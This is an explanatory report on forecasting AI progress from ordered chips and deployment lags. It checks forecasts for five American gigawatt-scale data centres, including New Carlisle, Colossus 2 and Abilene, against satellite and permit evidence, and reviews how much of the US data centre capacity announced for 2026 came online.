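# Forecasting AI capabilities from compute already purchased and from deployment lags

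## How chip orders become a forecast of AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips in large data centres. Training a model and answering its users both take enormous amounts of arithmetic, and the companies that build models buy or rent chips long before they can switch them on. A large data centre due to open in 2028 will usually have a site, a power supply and chips on order by the end of 2026. Forecasters use this delay by counting the hardware that companies have already ordered, estimating when it will run, and inferring what sort of model it could train and how much work that model could do.

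Some parts of the forecast are close to certain. If no factory can make a chip by 2028, no company will train a model on it in 2028. It is much harder to predict what a model trained on the available chips will be able to do, or how soon people will rely on it at work.

### Units

Compute means computing work. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it does each second, written FLOP/s.

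Chip counts can mislead because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Forecasters therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, rates one H100 at a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. The newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. An H100's peak speed is half as high with more precise 16-bit numbers, so two estimates of the same data centre can differ by a factor of two if they use different number formats.

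Companies often give the size of a data centre in watts rather than the number of chips. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, and is between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the end of 2025 without specifying which kind it meant. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI much more likely meant IT power, which gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If it meant facility power, the figure would be little more than 1 million. Newer generations of chips also do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI, a megawatt of IT power can run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to match about 1,210 H100s.

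### From order to everyday use

In August 2026, Nvidia announced on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would deploy 2 million more Nvidia processors between that quarter and the middle of 2028.

The factory that will make the chip must already exist or be nearly finished. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in 2026 that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, as quoted by the industry site SemiWiki. A plant begun at the end of 2026 will therefore add little before 2030. TSMC plans its capacity with customers at least two to three years ahead, according to a company statement on SemiWiki. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which three companies make and which was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025, according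 to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Nvidia reserves these supplies in advance, so its accounts give a fair idea of how far ahead hardware supply can be forecast. At the end of October 2026 it had committed $390 billion to suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Of this, $69 billion was due by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the year after that, and $26 billion later. These commitments therefore give a good picture of hardware supply in 2027, a partial one for 2028, and little information about later years.

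Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in the coming fiscal year. Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough parts, and it raised that forecast to 75% in November. While supply is the limit, chips given up by one buyer mostly go to others, so the world total changes little. But these growth figures measure revenue, and memory prices have risen steeply, so 75% growth in revenue does not imply 75% growth in compute.

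While the factory makes the chip, someone has to build the site that will house it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the August call that land, power and the building shell are often "a couple, two, three years out". According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), builders can finish a gigawatt-scale site in about two years. The lead time is the time from the decision to build or buy until the capacity can run. For most projects, the site and its power take up more of that time than the chips do.

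The next delay is the installation lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use. Nvidia records a sale on delivery, often to a server maker, and the hardware may still sit in storage, in transit or in an unfinished data center. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, but acknowledges that it lacks detailed evidence and relies on a few cases. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, used to need about three months and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. But many early GB200 systems sat idle for months in 2025 because their racks overheated. Nvidia reports that large cloud companies got its newest system, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month. When a fleet is growing fast, even a short lag means that a large share of its chips are not yet running. In Epoch AI's model, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but only 3.4 million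 of them were running.

The release lag is the time from when the chips start running to the public release of a model trained on them. It includes the training run, further tuning and safety tests. Frontier training runs had settled at around two months, according to reports cited in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025. If Nvidia delivers the AWS chip in January 2028, the chip could start work between mid-February and July. A two-month run would then end between April and September, and the public might see the model in the summer of 2028 or well into 2029.

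The last lag is adoption, the time between the release of a model that can do a task and its regular use for that task. It can be very short for a programmer who changes one setting, and very long elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that the drugs due for approval by 2030 are already in development, so a model that designs better molecules in 2028 will hardly affect them.

### The size of a training run

The compute of a training run is a product of four numbers:

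**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds**

The European Commission (2025) recommends this formula, among others, to developers who must find out whether their models fall under the stricter rules of the EU's AI Act. It accepts an error of 30%, which shows how rough the estimate can be even when a developer uses its own records.

The number of chips in a training run depends on orders, construction, how many chips a developer can link together, and how many it is willing to commit to one job. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. That run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

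Peak speed depends on the chip generation and the number format. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips in the leading systems and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year, so the systems' total performance grew about 2.5 times a year.

No large cluster sustains its peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some fail. The Commission assumes 50% of peak speed in its examples. Meta trained its earlier Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, according to a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. That works out to about 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak speed.

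Developers choose how long to train, and a decision to train for longer doesn't show up in chip orders. Epoch AI found that training duration had grown by 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense. A developer who trains that long is stuck with old methods while rivals move on to better ones. The growth in duration is hard to reconcile with reports that runs have settled at two months. On the same chips, a nine-month run uses 4.5 times as much compute as a two-month run. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about a third of past growth in training compute to longer runs, about 40% to more chips and 27% to better ones.

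Besides the final training run, developers use chips for experiments, most of which never become products, and for inference, which means running finished models for users. About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, went to research and development, which included both the experiments and the training of released models. Google allocates about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and Meta needs a large part of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show. The chips are largely interchangeable between these uses, so a company can change the split without buying more, and outsiders learn of the change late, if at all.

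### Why compute should predict ability

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their errors fall in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Developers have invested heavily in the expectation that these laws will hold. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown by 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. *AI in 2030* finds that extending the trend from 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. European law also infers capability from compute. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

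Better text prediction does not translate directly into useful abilities, though. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, training compute explained only about 45% of the variation in scores between models. Compute predicts scores better when one developer scales up a training method it already uses. It is least predictive for abilities that have not appeared yet, because the score of a model that is only guessing doesn't show how much more compute it would need to start improving.

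Algorithmic progress further weakens the link between chips and capabilities, because a better training method can give the same ability for less compute. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A method that halves the compute required is worth as much as doubling the chips. Such gains can be abrupt, as the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 shows. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. On Epoch AI's index of test results, the best models have since gained 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without this ability. A forecaster who watched only the chips would have missed this change of pace, because a single growth rate of 5 times a year describes training compute for the whole period since 2020. Better methods don't account for all of the improvement,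 since reasoning models also use much more compute on each answer.

Epoch AI replies that the most valuable inventions are those that let developers make good use of more compute, and some evidence suggests that finding them takes compute too. If so, chip supply would set the pace of both research and training. Epoch AI lists this as a key uncertainty, and critics who expect software to advance faster than hardware dispute it.

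### Bounds and forecasts

Purchased hardware is most useful for setting an upper bound on the size of a training run. A forecaster estimates the most chips a single company could bring together, then calculates how much computation they would perform if they ran efficiently for nine months. No run can be larger, since none can use chips that do not exist. Even a correct bound can be a poor guide to what will happen. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied company might put 26% of American AI data centre capacity into one run by 2030. A year later it estimated that a frontier run was using about 2.5% of installed capacity. With runs growing 4 to 5 times a year and installed capacity 2.3 times, that share roughly doubles every year and would reach 100% in five to seven years. Over one to three years, then, runs are usually limited by how many chips one developer can obtain and pay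 for, rather than by the world's stock. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI and Anthropic can for now expand faster than world supply by taking a larger share of it.

An upper bound on compute is also not an upper bound on ability, because better methods can get more out of the same chips.

A central forecast uses the likely value of each number instead of the largest possible one, and allows for construction delays, idle chips and competing uses. The result is a range, usually a wide one. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, made after that date, still ran from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Orders also vary in how firm they are. The 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware that OpenAI plans to take through 2030 include both existing and planned commitments. Even Nvidia, which has an incentive to describe its customers' plans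 as settled, told investors that the leading AI developers are growing faster than their balance sheets can support.

A lower bound on AI progress would be the most useful result for anyone who has to prepare for AI, but it is the hardest to defend. It requires that the chips arrive, that a developer uses them to train a better model instead of serving more users, and that the extra compute makes the model more capable. The closest thing in *AI in 2030* is the expectation, which Epoch AI calls a minimal baseline, that models should keep improving with scale on tasks where they are already improving. That is a sensible default, but it is an extrapolation that delivered chips do not guarantee.

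Anyone making a dated prediction about AI therefore has to answer three questions, and can get one wrong while getting the others right. The first is whether the hardware will arrive on time and at the announced size, which satellite images and company accounts can usually show within months. The second is what the hardware will make possible, and the evidence for that is the performance of the models developers train on it. The third is when people will use that ability regularly. A late data centre delays the models that depend on it, while a better training method can bring an ability forward without new chips. The speed of adoption depends mostly on the people and organisations that would have to change how they work, and chip orders contain almost no information about them.

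## Five gigawatt data centres due in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five American data centres would probably pass 1 gigawatt (GW) of facility power during 2026. A gigawatt is roughly what a million homes use. When the forecast came out on 4 November 2025, all five sites were already running some chips and adding buildings, and they were expected to reach 1 GW two to eight months later. This should be close to the easiest case for a forecast based on committed compute.

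The New Carlisle site in Indiana, where Amazon runs its own chips for Anthropic, was due first, in January 2026. Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), was due in February. Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, near Atlanta, was a borderline case, due in March. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio was due in May, and the Abilene site in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, was due in July.

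By the end of November 2026, two of the five data centres were clearly above 1 GW and a third probably was. All three reached 1 GW two to four months late. The other two were still below it.

### From satellite image to chip count

Company announcements and news reports reveal most sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers then find the site on satellite images by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Free images arrive about every three days if the weather allows, and are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the researchers have to buy commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better.

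Permit applications can show what a developer plans for the unbuilt parts of a site. Backup generators burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints of the whole campus. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's full load, but it has become less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly install too little backup to cover that load.

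The next step is to turn cooling into power. Almost all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much computing equipment a building can run. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and uses it to estimate the capacity of a unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas follow:

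**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. The default is 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. At a Google site in Omaha, the estimate from seven cooling towers with two fans each was 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit.

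The researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. One building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which is about 2 kilowatts per chip. Each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so the building has about 127,000 H100-equivalents. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, the researchers assume that the owner installed whatever it was buying one quarter earlier. If a company has disclosed both the type and number of chips, they can work backwards to a more reliable estimate of power than they would get from the fans.

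Epoch AI estimates these dates using the rule of thumb that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI doesn't count the building as operating until there is evidence of both. A site passes 1 GW when its operating buildings add up to that much.

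The power estimates are uncertain because, according to the specifications, a cooling unit could have half or twice the capacity that the model predicts. In practice the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of the available reference values, but this overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had tuned it on those same values. A further analysis found that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 700 MW, there is therefore about an 80% chance that the true value is between 500 and 980 MW. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause larger errors. The model once gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

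These error ranges all apply to power. The dates are based only on the 150-day rule and comparison with earlier buildings, and they caused most of the problems in 2026.

### The five sites a year later

Epoch AI's late-November estimates are for IT power, whereas the forecast was for facility power. Overhead adds 20 to 50% to IT power, which gives the ranges below.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 | Facility power | Above 1 GW? |
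|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1,244–1,556 MW | Yes, since about March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,495–1,869 MW | Yes, since about June |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Fayetteville) | March 2026, borderline | 636 MW | 763–954 MW | No |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 811–1,014 MW | Almost certainly not |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 989–1,236 MW | Probably, since November |

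An error of a factor of 1.4 would be enough to put New Carlisle below the threshold or Atlanta above it. Epoch AI made the forecast and the estimates used to check it, so the amount of outside evidence for each site matters.

Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans to count, so the estimates for New Carlisle use permits and chip numbers instead. They got some support in October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running there, which was consistent with the seven buildings then thought to be in operation. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site at 626 MW of IT power in December 2025 and 910 MW from 23 March 2026. With Amazon's usual overhead of 20%, the March figure comes to about 1,090 MW of facility power. The site reached that level two months after the forecast date and just over two years after land clearing began.

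Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026) reported Musk's announcement in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was already running at 1 GW and would reach 1.5 GW by April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* later put the site's IT power at 239 MW in January, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in mid-June. The site is the best documented of the five because SpaceX listed the chips and power of each cluster in the filing for its stock market listing. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* also counted about 1.3 GW of generating capacity for the site on satellite images from May. Colossus 2 therefore passed 1 GW of facility power around June, four months after the forecast date and five months after Musk's announcement. xAI had projected 12 months from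 the start of construction to a gigawatt and needed about 15.5, which was faster than any of the other four sites.

Colossus 2's current size is uncertain. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed it at 946 MW, second to New Carlisle. The 1,246 MW figure appeared later that month. Both figures are well over the threshold once overhead is added, so the grade doesn't depend on which is right. At the end of November the local utility connected the site to its grid, and Musk said this would bring almost a gigawatt of extra power. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, notes that the utility did not confirm the figure and that it is unclear how much of SpaceX's installed equipment in the area has power.

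IT power at Microsoft's Atlanta site doubled in June, from 321 to 636 MW, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* projects no further growth. Even with 50% overhead, the site's total power would stay below 1 GW. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, but it is not known whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

The forecast for Prometheus was the furthest off. In January 2026 Epoch AI still expected the site to exceed 1,360 MW by late in the year, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Part of the error was in which buildings Epoch AI counted. An industry expert told them that five of Meta's data centres there, and one of its large weatherproof server tents, were not for the AI cluster. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that they removed these in April, which cut their estimate of the site's final size from 1.2 million to 1.0 million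 H100-equivalents.

The rest of the error came from electricity. Meta can put up tents quickly, but they need power from new gas plants next to them. An infrared drone video from 31 August, described in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, showed warm roof vents on only four of the six tents beside the southern plant, whose turbines were running at about 69% of capacity. In the north, twelve tents looked finished but had no power. The researchers' current figure of 676 MW assumes that both plants were fully running by 30 November, a date they inferred from permits and project documents. On their present schedule, Prometheus will pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2027, depending on its overhead.

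Even estimates of past capacity can change a lot. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, with 760,000 H100-equivalents on 28 May. By October it had lowered its estimate for the same period to 419,000.

### The delay at Abilene

Abilene has eight similar buildings. Workers began clearing land for the first two at the end of May 2024. Vertical construction started that September, and 12 months later the developer, Crusoe, announced that they were operational. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* calls this the fastest timeline Cleanview had measured.

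The announcement slightly overstated progress. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows the first building fully operational in late September 2025, when trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. The second followed around Christmas, bringing IT power to 206 MW. The July forecast left about seven months to bring the other six online.

In early March 2026 the press reported that Oracle and OpenAI had cancelled an expansion at Abilene, a separate 600 MW project next to the eight buildings. Financing talks had failed, and power for the extra site was about a year away, by which time newer chips would be on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) reported that winter weather had also disrupted the liquid cooling and put several buildings out of action for days, but that the original campus was still due for completion by the middle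 of the year. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" and said the rest of the campus was on schedule (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, 2026).

The third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete in satellite images from 24 March, and Epoch AI listed them as running from 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle wrote in a promotional post about its progress that 200 MW was already operational at the site, which was only enough for the first two buildings. Epoch AI moved the start date for the third and fourth to late May that same day. After reviewing the seventh and eighth, it also moved their start date from July to November.

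From above, a finished building looks much the same whether or not its chips are running. In March, the only visible hint that the new buildings were not yet operating was that fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two that were. The estimated start of operation came nearly two months after the image that showed a complete exterior.

Later the estimates were too low. On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the public figure stayed at 421 MW until 28 October. For almost seven weeks, it understated the site's capacity by about a third.

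Six buildings are not quite enough to meet the forecast. Epoch AI estimates 147 MW of facility power per building, after comparing six sources that ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Six buildings would therefore total 882 MW and seven would total 1,029 MW, so Abilene needs the seventh to pass 1 GW. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimates that the eighth will start operating on 1 November, because it looked in March roughly as the third had looked the previous September, and Epoch AI counted seven months from then until the third started. But its own revised timeline has the third starting in late May, which makes the gap eight months and would move the eighth to late November. With either date, Abilene would be about four months behind the forecast and would probably, but not certainly, be above 1 GW by the end of the year.

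A four-month delay is small compared with the 29 months since workers first cleared the land, but large for a forecast made eight months ahead. Such delays are common among American projects generally, and the dates for many sites at an earlier stage are much less certain.

### The next record

Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center*, found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase per year. A second analysis by Epoch AI, from September, found that the record for IT power doubled every ten months, a 2.3-fold increase per year. Computing capacity grew faster than power because newer chips are more efficient.

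In June 2026, Cottier also forecast that no data centre would have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the record would return to its trend around the start of 2028. The underlying projections were that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and that Google's Goodnight site in Texas would overtake it with 2.0 million in October 2027. A site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would follow with 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana with 3.7 million in January 2028. This would only roughly return the record to trend, since doubling every seven months would give about 5 million by then.

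No other site has overtaken Colossus 2 so far, but the long pause in the June projections has not happened, because Colossus 2 has grown by about a third since June. It now has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which is almost exactly the record that the seven-month trend would predict.

Projections for the sites that were supposed to end the pause have changed too. Between June and September, the date for Goodnight's first building moved from June to December 2026. In October Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In November 2025 Microsoft's Wisconsin site was due for completion in September 2027, but that date has since moved to the second quarter of 2028. Hyperion's date hasn't changed, and its projected size has risen slightly, to 4.1 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*.

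Musk wrote on 6 December 2026 that Colossus 2 would reach about twice its current 1,246 MW within about 30 days, according to Tesla Mag's *Colossus 2 doublera « d'ici 30 jours »* (2026). ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that SpaceX is adding about 420,000 Nvidia chips at two more locations nearby, for a total of about 1.2 million. At the site's present power per chip, that total would need about 2.6 GW, so the announced purchases are at least consistent with Musk's claim. The chips would amount to roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, twice the current record. Musk's last claim of a gigawatt at the site came five months before the site reached it, and a similar delay would put the doubling in the middle of 2027.

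Even at that later date, the June projections would have missed the largest site in the world by a wide margin. A list of known construction sites sets an upper limit only for as long as it takes to build something new, and SpaceX has shown that a company can add to an existing campus in well under a year. Beyond that point, the list shows only what companies had planned when it was last updated.

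### What the largest site limits

The record does limit how much compute a single training run at one site could use. If a developer ran all of Colossus 2's present chips for nine months at half their 8-bit peak speed, the run would use about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 850 times as much as the training of Llama 3.1 405B. A two-month run would use less than 8 × 10^27 FLOP.

No one is likely to use the site that way. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceX itself as users of Colossus 2, and Musk intends one of the two new locations for inference. The buildings at a site may not share a network, because Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not they are connected. Its power figures are also for capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that.

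A developer can also exceed the capacity of its largest site by linking several sites. In November 2025 Microsoft said that it would connect its Atlanta site to existing data centres elsewhere in the country, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI 'super factory' online* (2025). Google was already doing this. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) calls the older Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in operation, but makes an exception for Google because of its skill at training across data centres. Meta has linked Prometheus to rented capacity in the surrounding region, and the combined cluster has reached 1 GW, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. Whether Prometheus met its forecast therefore depends partly on whether the rented capacity is counted.

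The need for such links is growing. Training compute for frontier models has grown about 5 times a year, while the computing capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3 times a year. Over two years, that is a factor of 25 compared with 11, so developers have to make up the difference by training for longer, using a larger share of each site, or using several sites at once. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that if the trend held, the largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Apart from the expansion Musk has announced, no site would clearly be large enough by late 2027 on Epoch's current projections.

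Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, and Atlanta, which OpenAI probably uses, has another 769,000. Together they have about a fifth more computing capacity than Colossus 2, and OpenAI could already combine them if Microsoft made all of Atlanta available and the link between Texas and Georgia were good enough. To put an upper bound on one developer's largest run, a forecaster would need to know all the computing capacity the developer can rent and connect, and those contracts are often secret. The sites that Epoch AI tracks also contain only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30 to 79%).

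## US data centre capacity announced for 2026 and 2027

All five gigawatt-scale sites were already running chips when Epoch AI forecast dates for them. Most of the capacity that developers had announced for 2026 was at a much earlier stage, and some of it had no customer and no settled power supply.

In *Data center outlook*, published by the energy research firm Sightline Climate in February 2026, Wang (2026) counted at least 16 GW of capacity due that year across about 140 large projects. Only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity had slipped, and developers had quietly moved the dates of another 10% of projects. Wang concluded that 30 to 50% of the 2026 capacity would probably not come online by the end of the year. This range is partly a judgement,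 since 69% of the capacity was not under construction and some of those projects would have to catch up to keep the shortfall to 50%.

Several outlets turned this into a claim that half of American data centres had been cancelled. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) makes clear that the 16 GW was a worldwide figure and that Sightline knew of only nine cancellations. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reported the same range from another firm, Currence. Currence's figures match Sightline's down to the number of projects, so they don't count as independent evidence.

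The sharpest criticism came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a competing forecast. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) argued that Sightline was mostly tracking large public announcements, which are the projects most likely to slip. By their count, two cloud companies had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. They also thought that many of the projects counted as late had never had a realistic date. One example was Data City, a planned 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW was due to open in 2026. Satellite images showed no work on the site, and the developer's website had little on it besides a contact button.

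Knuhtsen and colleagues are right that Sightline's list is far from complete. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW completed worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone.

SynMax, which analyses satellite images, reached a similar result to Sightline's by a different method. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes the finding, which the Financial Times first reported. About 40% of the projects due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late. One of these projects was a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of the year, which Oracle is to equip for OpenAI. By early April, builders had cleared land for six of the ten buildings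 and begun work on one. At another OpenAI site, in Milam County, only one building was under construction.

OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, the Milam developer, all said their projects were on schedule. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because the Stargate partners, including OpenAI and Oracle, don't publish their timelines. A company could be meeting its internal schedule even if it has missed the date in its press release.

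### How 2026 turned out

In May 2026, Goldman Sachs expected the United States to add 13.6 GW of data centre capacity that year. In October it raised its forecast of total US capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 GW, to 64 GW, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026). By November it expected 18 GW of additions, according to HeadTopics' *Goldman Sachs Forecasts 52 Gigawatts of US Data Center Power by 2028* (2026).

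Part of the 18 GW was still a forecast. Capacity had grown by nearly 30% in the year to late November, according to The Business Times' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand* (2026). Goldman's figures imply about 45 GW at the end of 2025, so developers had added roughly 13 GW with five weeks of the year left. The final figure should be between 13 and 18 GW.

That total doesn't show how many of Sightline's 140 projects were late. Many could have been, with projects that Sightline hadn't listed making up the difference. Forecasts of total capacity had also been too low the year before. Utility Dive reported that BloombergNEF found more capacity in almost every US region at the end of 2025 than it had expected.

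Goldman's method gives a rough idea of how much to discount a schedule. Historically, about 72% of the data centres due within the next four quarters opened on time. Because of shortages and duplicate applications, Goldman assumed only 60% for the coming year and 50% for the two years after that. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Likely to Surge* (2026) shows that the 13.6 GW forecast already included this discount, with 2.2 GW completed in the first quarter and about 11.5 GW to come. Dividing the 11.5 GW by 0.6 gives about 19 GW, so with the 2.2 GW already completed, developers had scheduled about 21 GW for the whole year. An outcome of 13 to 18 GW would be about 60% to 85% of that. The true on-time share may be somewhat lower, because the outcome could include projects that were not on the schedule in May.

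These comparisons are valid only within one firm's data. S&P Global (2026) put the grid power of American data centres, including cryptocurrency mining, at 64.4 GW in 2025. Goldman expected that level only at the end of 2026.

Sources also define "delayed" differently. SynMax counts a project as late after three months, while Sightline's forecast covers capacity that isn't ready by the end of the year. Four of the five gigawatt sites were more than three months behind Epoch AI's forecast dates, a higher share than SynMax's 40%. But by late November those five sites had between 91 and 99% of the 5 GW forecast, even with each site capped at 1 GW. A project can be late when most of its capacity is running, for example when a campus has six of its eight buildings in operation.

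Sightline's capacity figures look worse because its list includes many projects that had barely begun. Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers. The five gigawatt sites belonged to experienced companies that had already committed billions of dollars to them.

The record is much better once construction begins. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) studied 138 American projects due in 2025, with a combined capacity of 9 GW, and found that the median build time had fallen by five months. Larger projects no longer tended to take longer. SynMax attributes the improvement to standard designs, prefabricated parts and temporary structures such as Meta's tents. It excluded extreme delays from the median, which therefore describes a typical project and is of little use for estimating the risk of an extreme delay.

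According to the same report, nearly 600 projects totalling more than 30 GW were originally due in 2026. By April, SynMax thought that about 200 of them, totalling 10 GW, were likely to meet that date. Forecasters can therefore learn more from whether construction has started than from the announced date.

### Power, equipment, labour and permits

Power is the most common obstacle. In a worldwide survey of 400 industry professionals by the project management company Turner & Townsend, 56% called access to electricity a significant problem. More than half said a grid connection usually takes one to two years, and nearly a third said it takes longer, according to UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026* (2026).

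Developers can avoid the wait by generating their own power, but they need turbines, gas and an air permit. The developer of Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, split its gas turbines into two plants, each just below the pollution limit for a stricter permit, but state officials found that both could exceed it. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal regulator opened a full review of the route. In June Oracle still told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it in 2029.

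Electrical equipment also has long lead times. Suppliers quote three to five years for one small part that large transformers can't ship without. Several major manufacturers are sold out of their main equipment for the next three to four years. A developer that hasn't ordered most of its electrical equipment is unlikely to open a large site in 2027.

Construction also needs electricians and pipe fitters, who are scarce. Just over a quarter of respondents to a Turner & Townsend survey thought their contractors could handle the work already lined up. At a Nebius site in New Jersey, the shell went up quickly, but the cooling and electrical work took much longer. The developer had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but only about 25 MW had power in mid-December.

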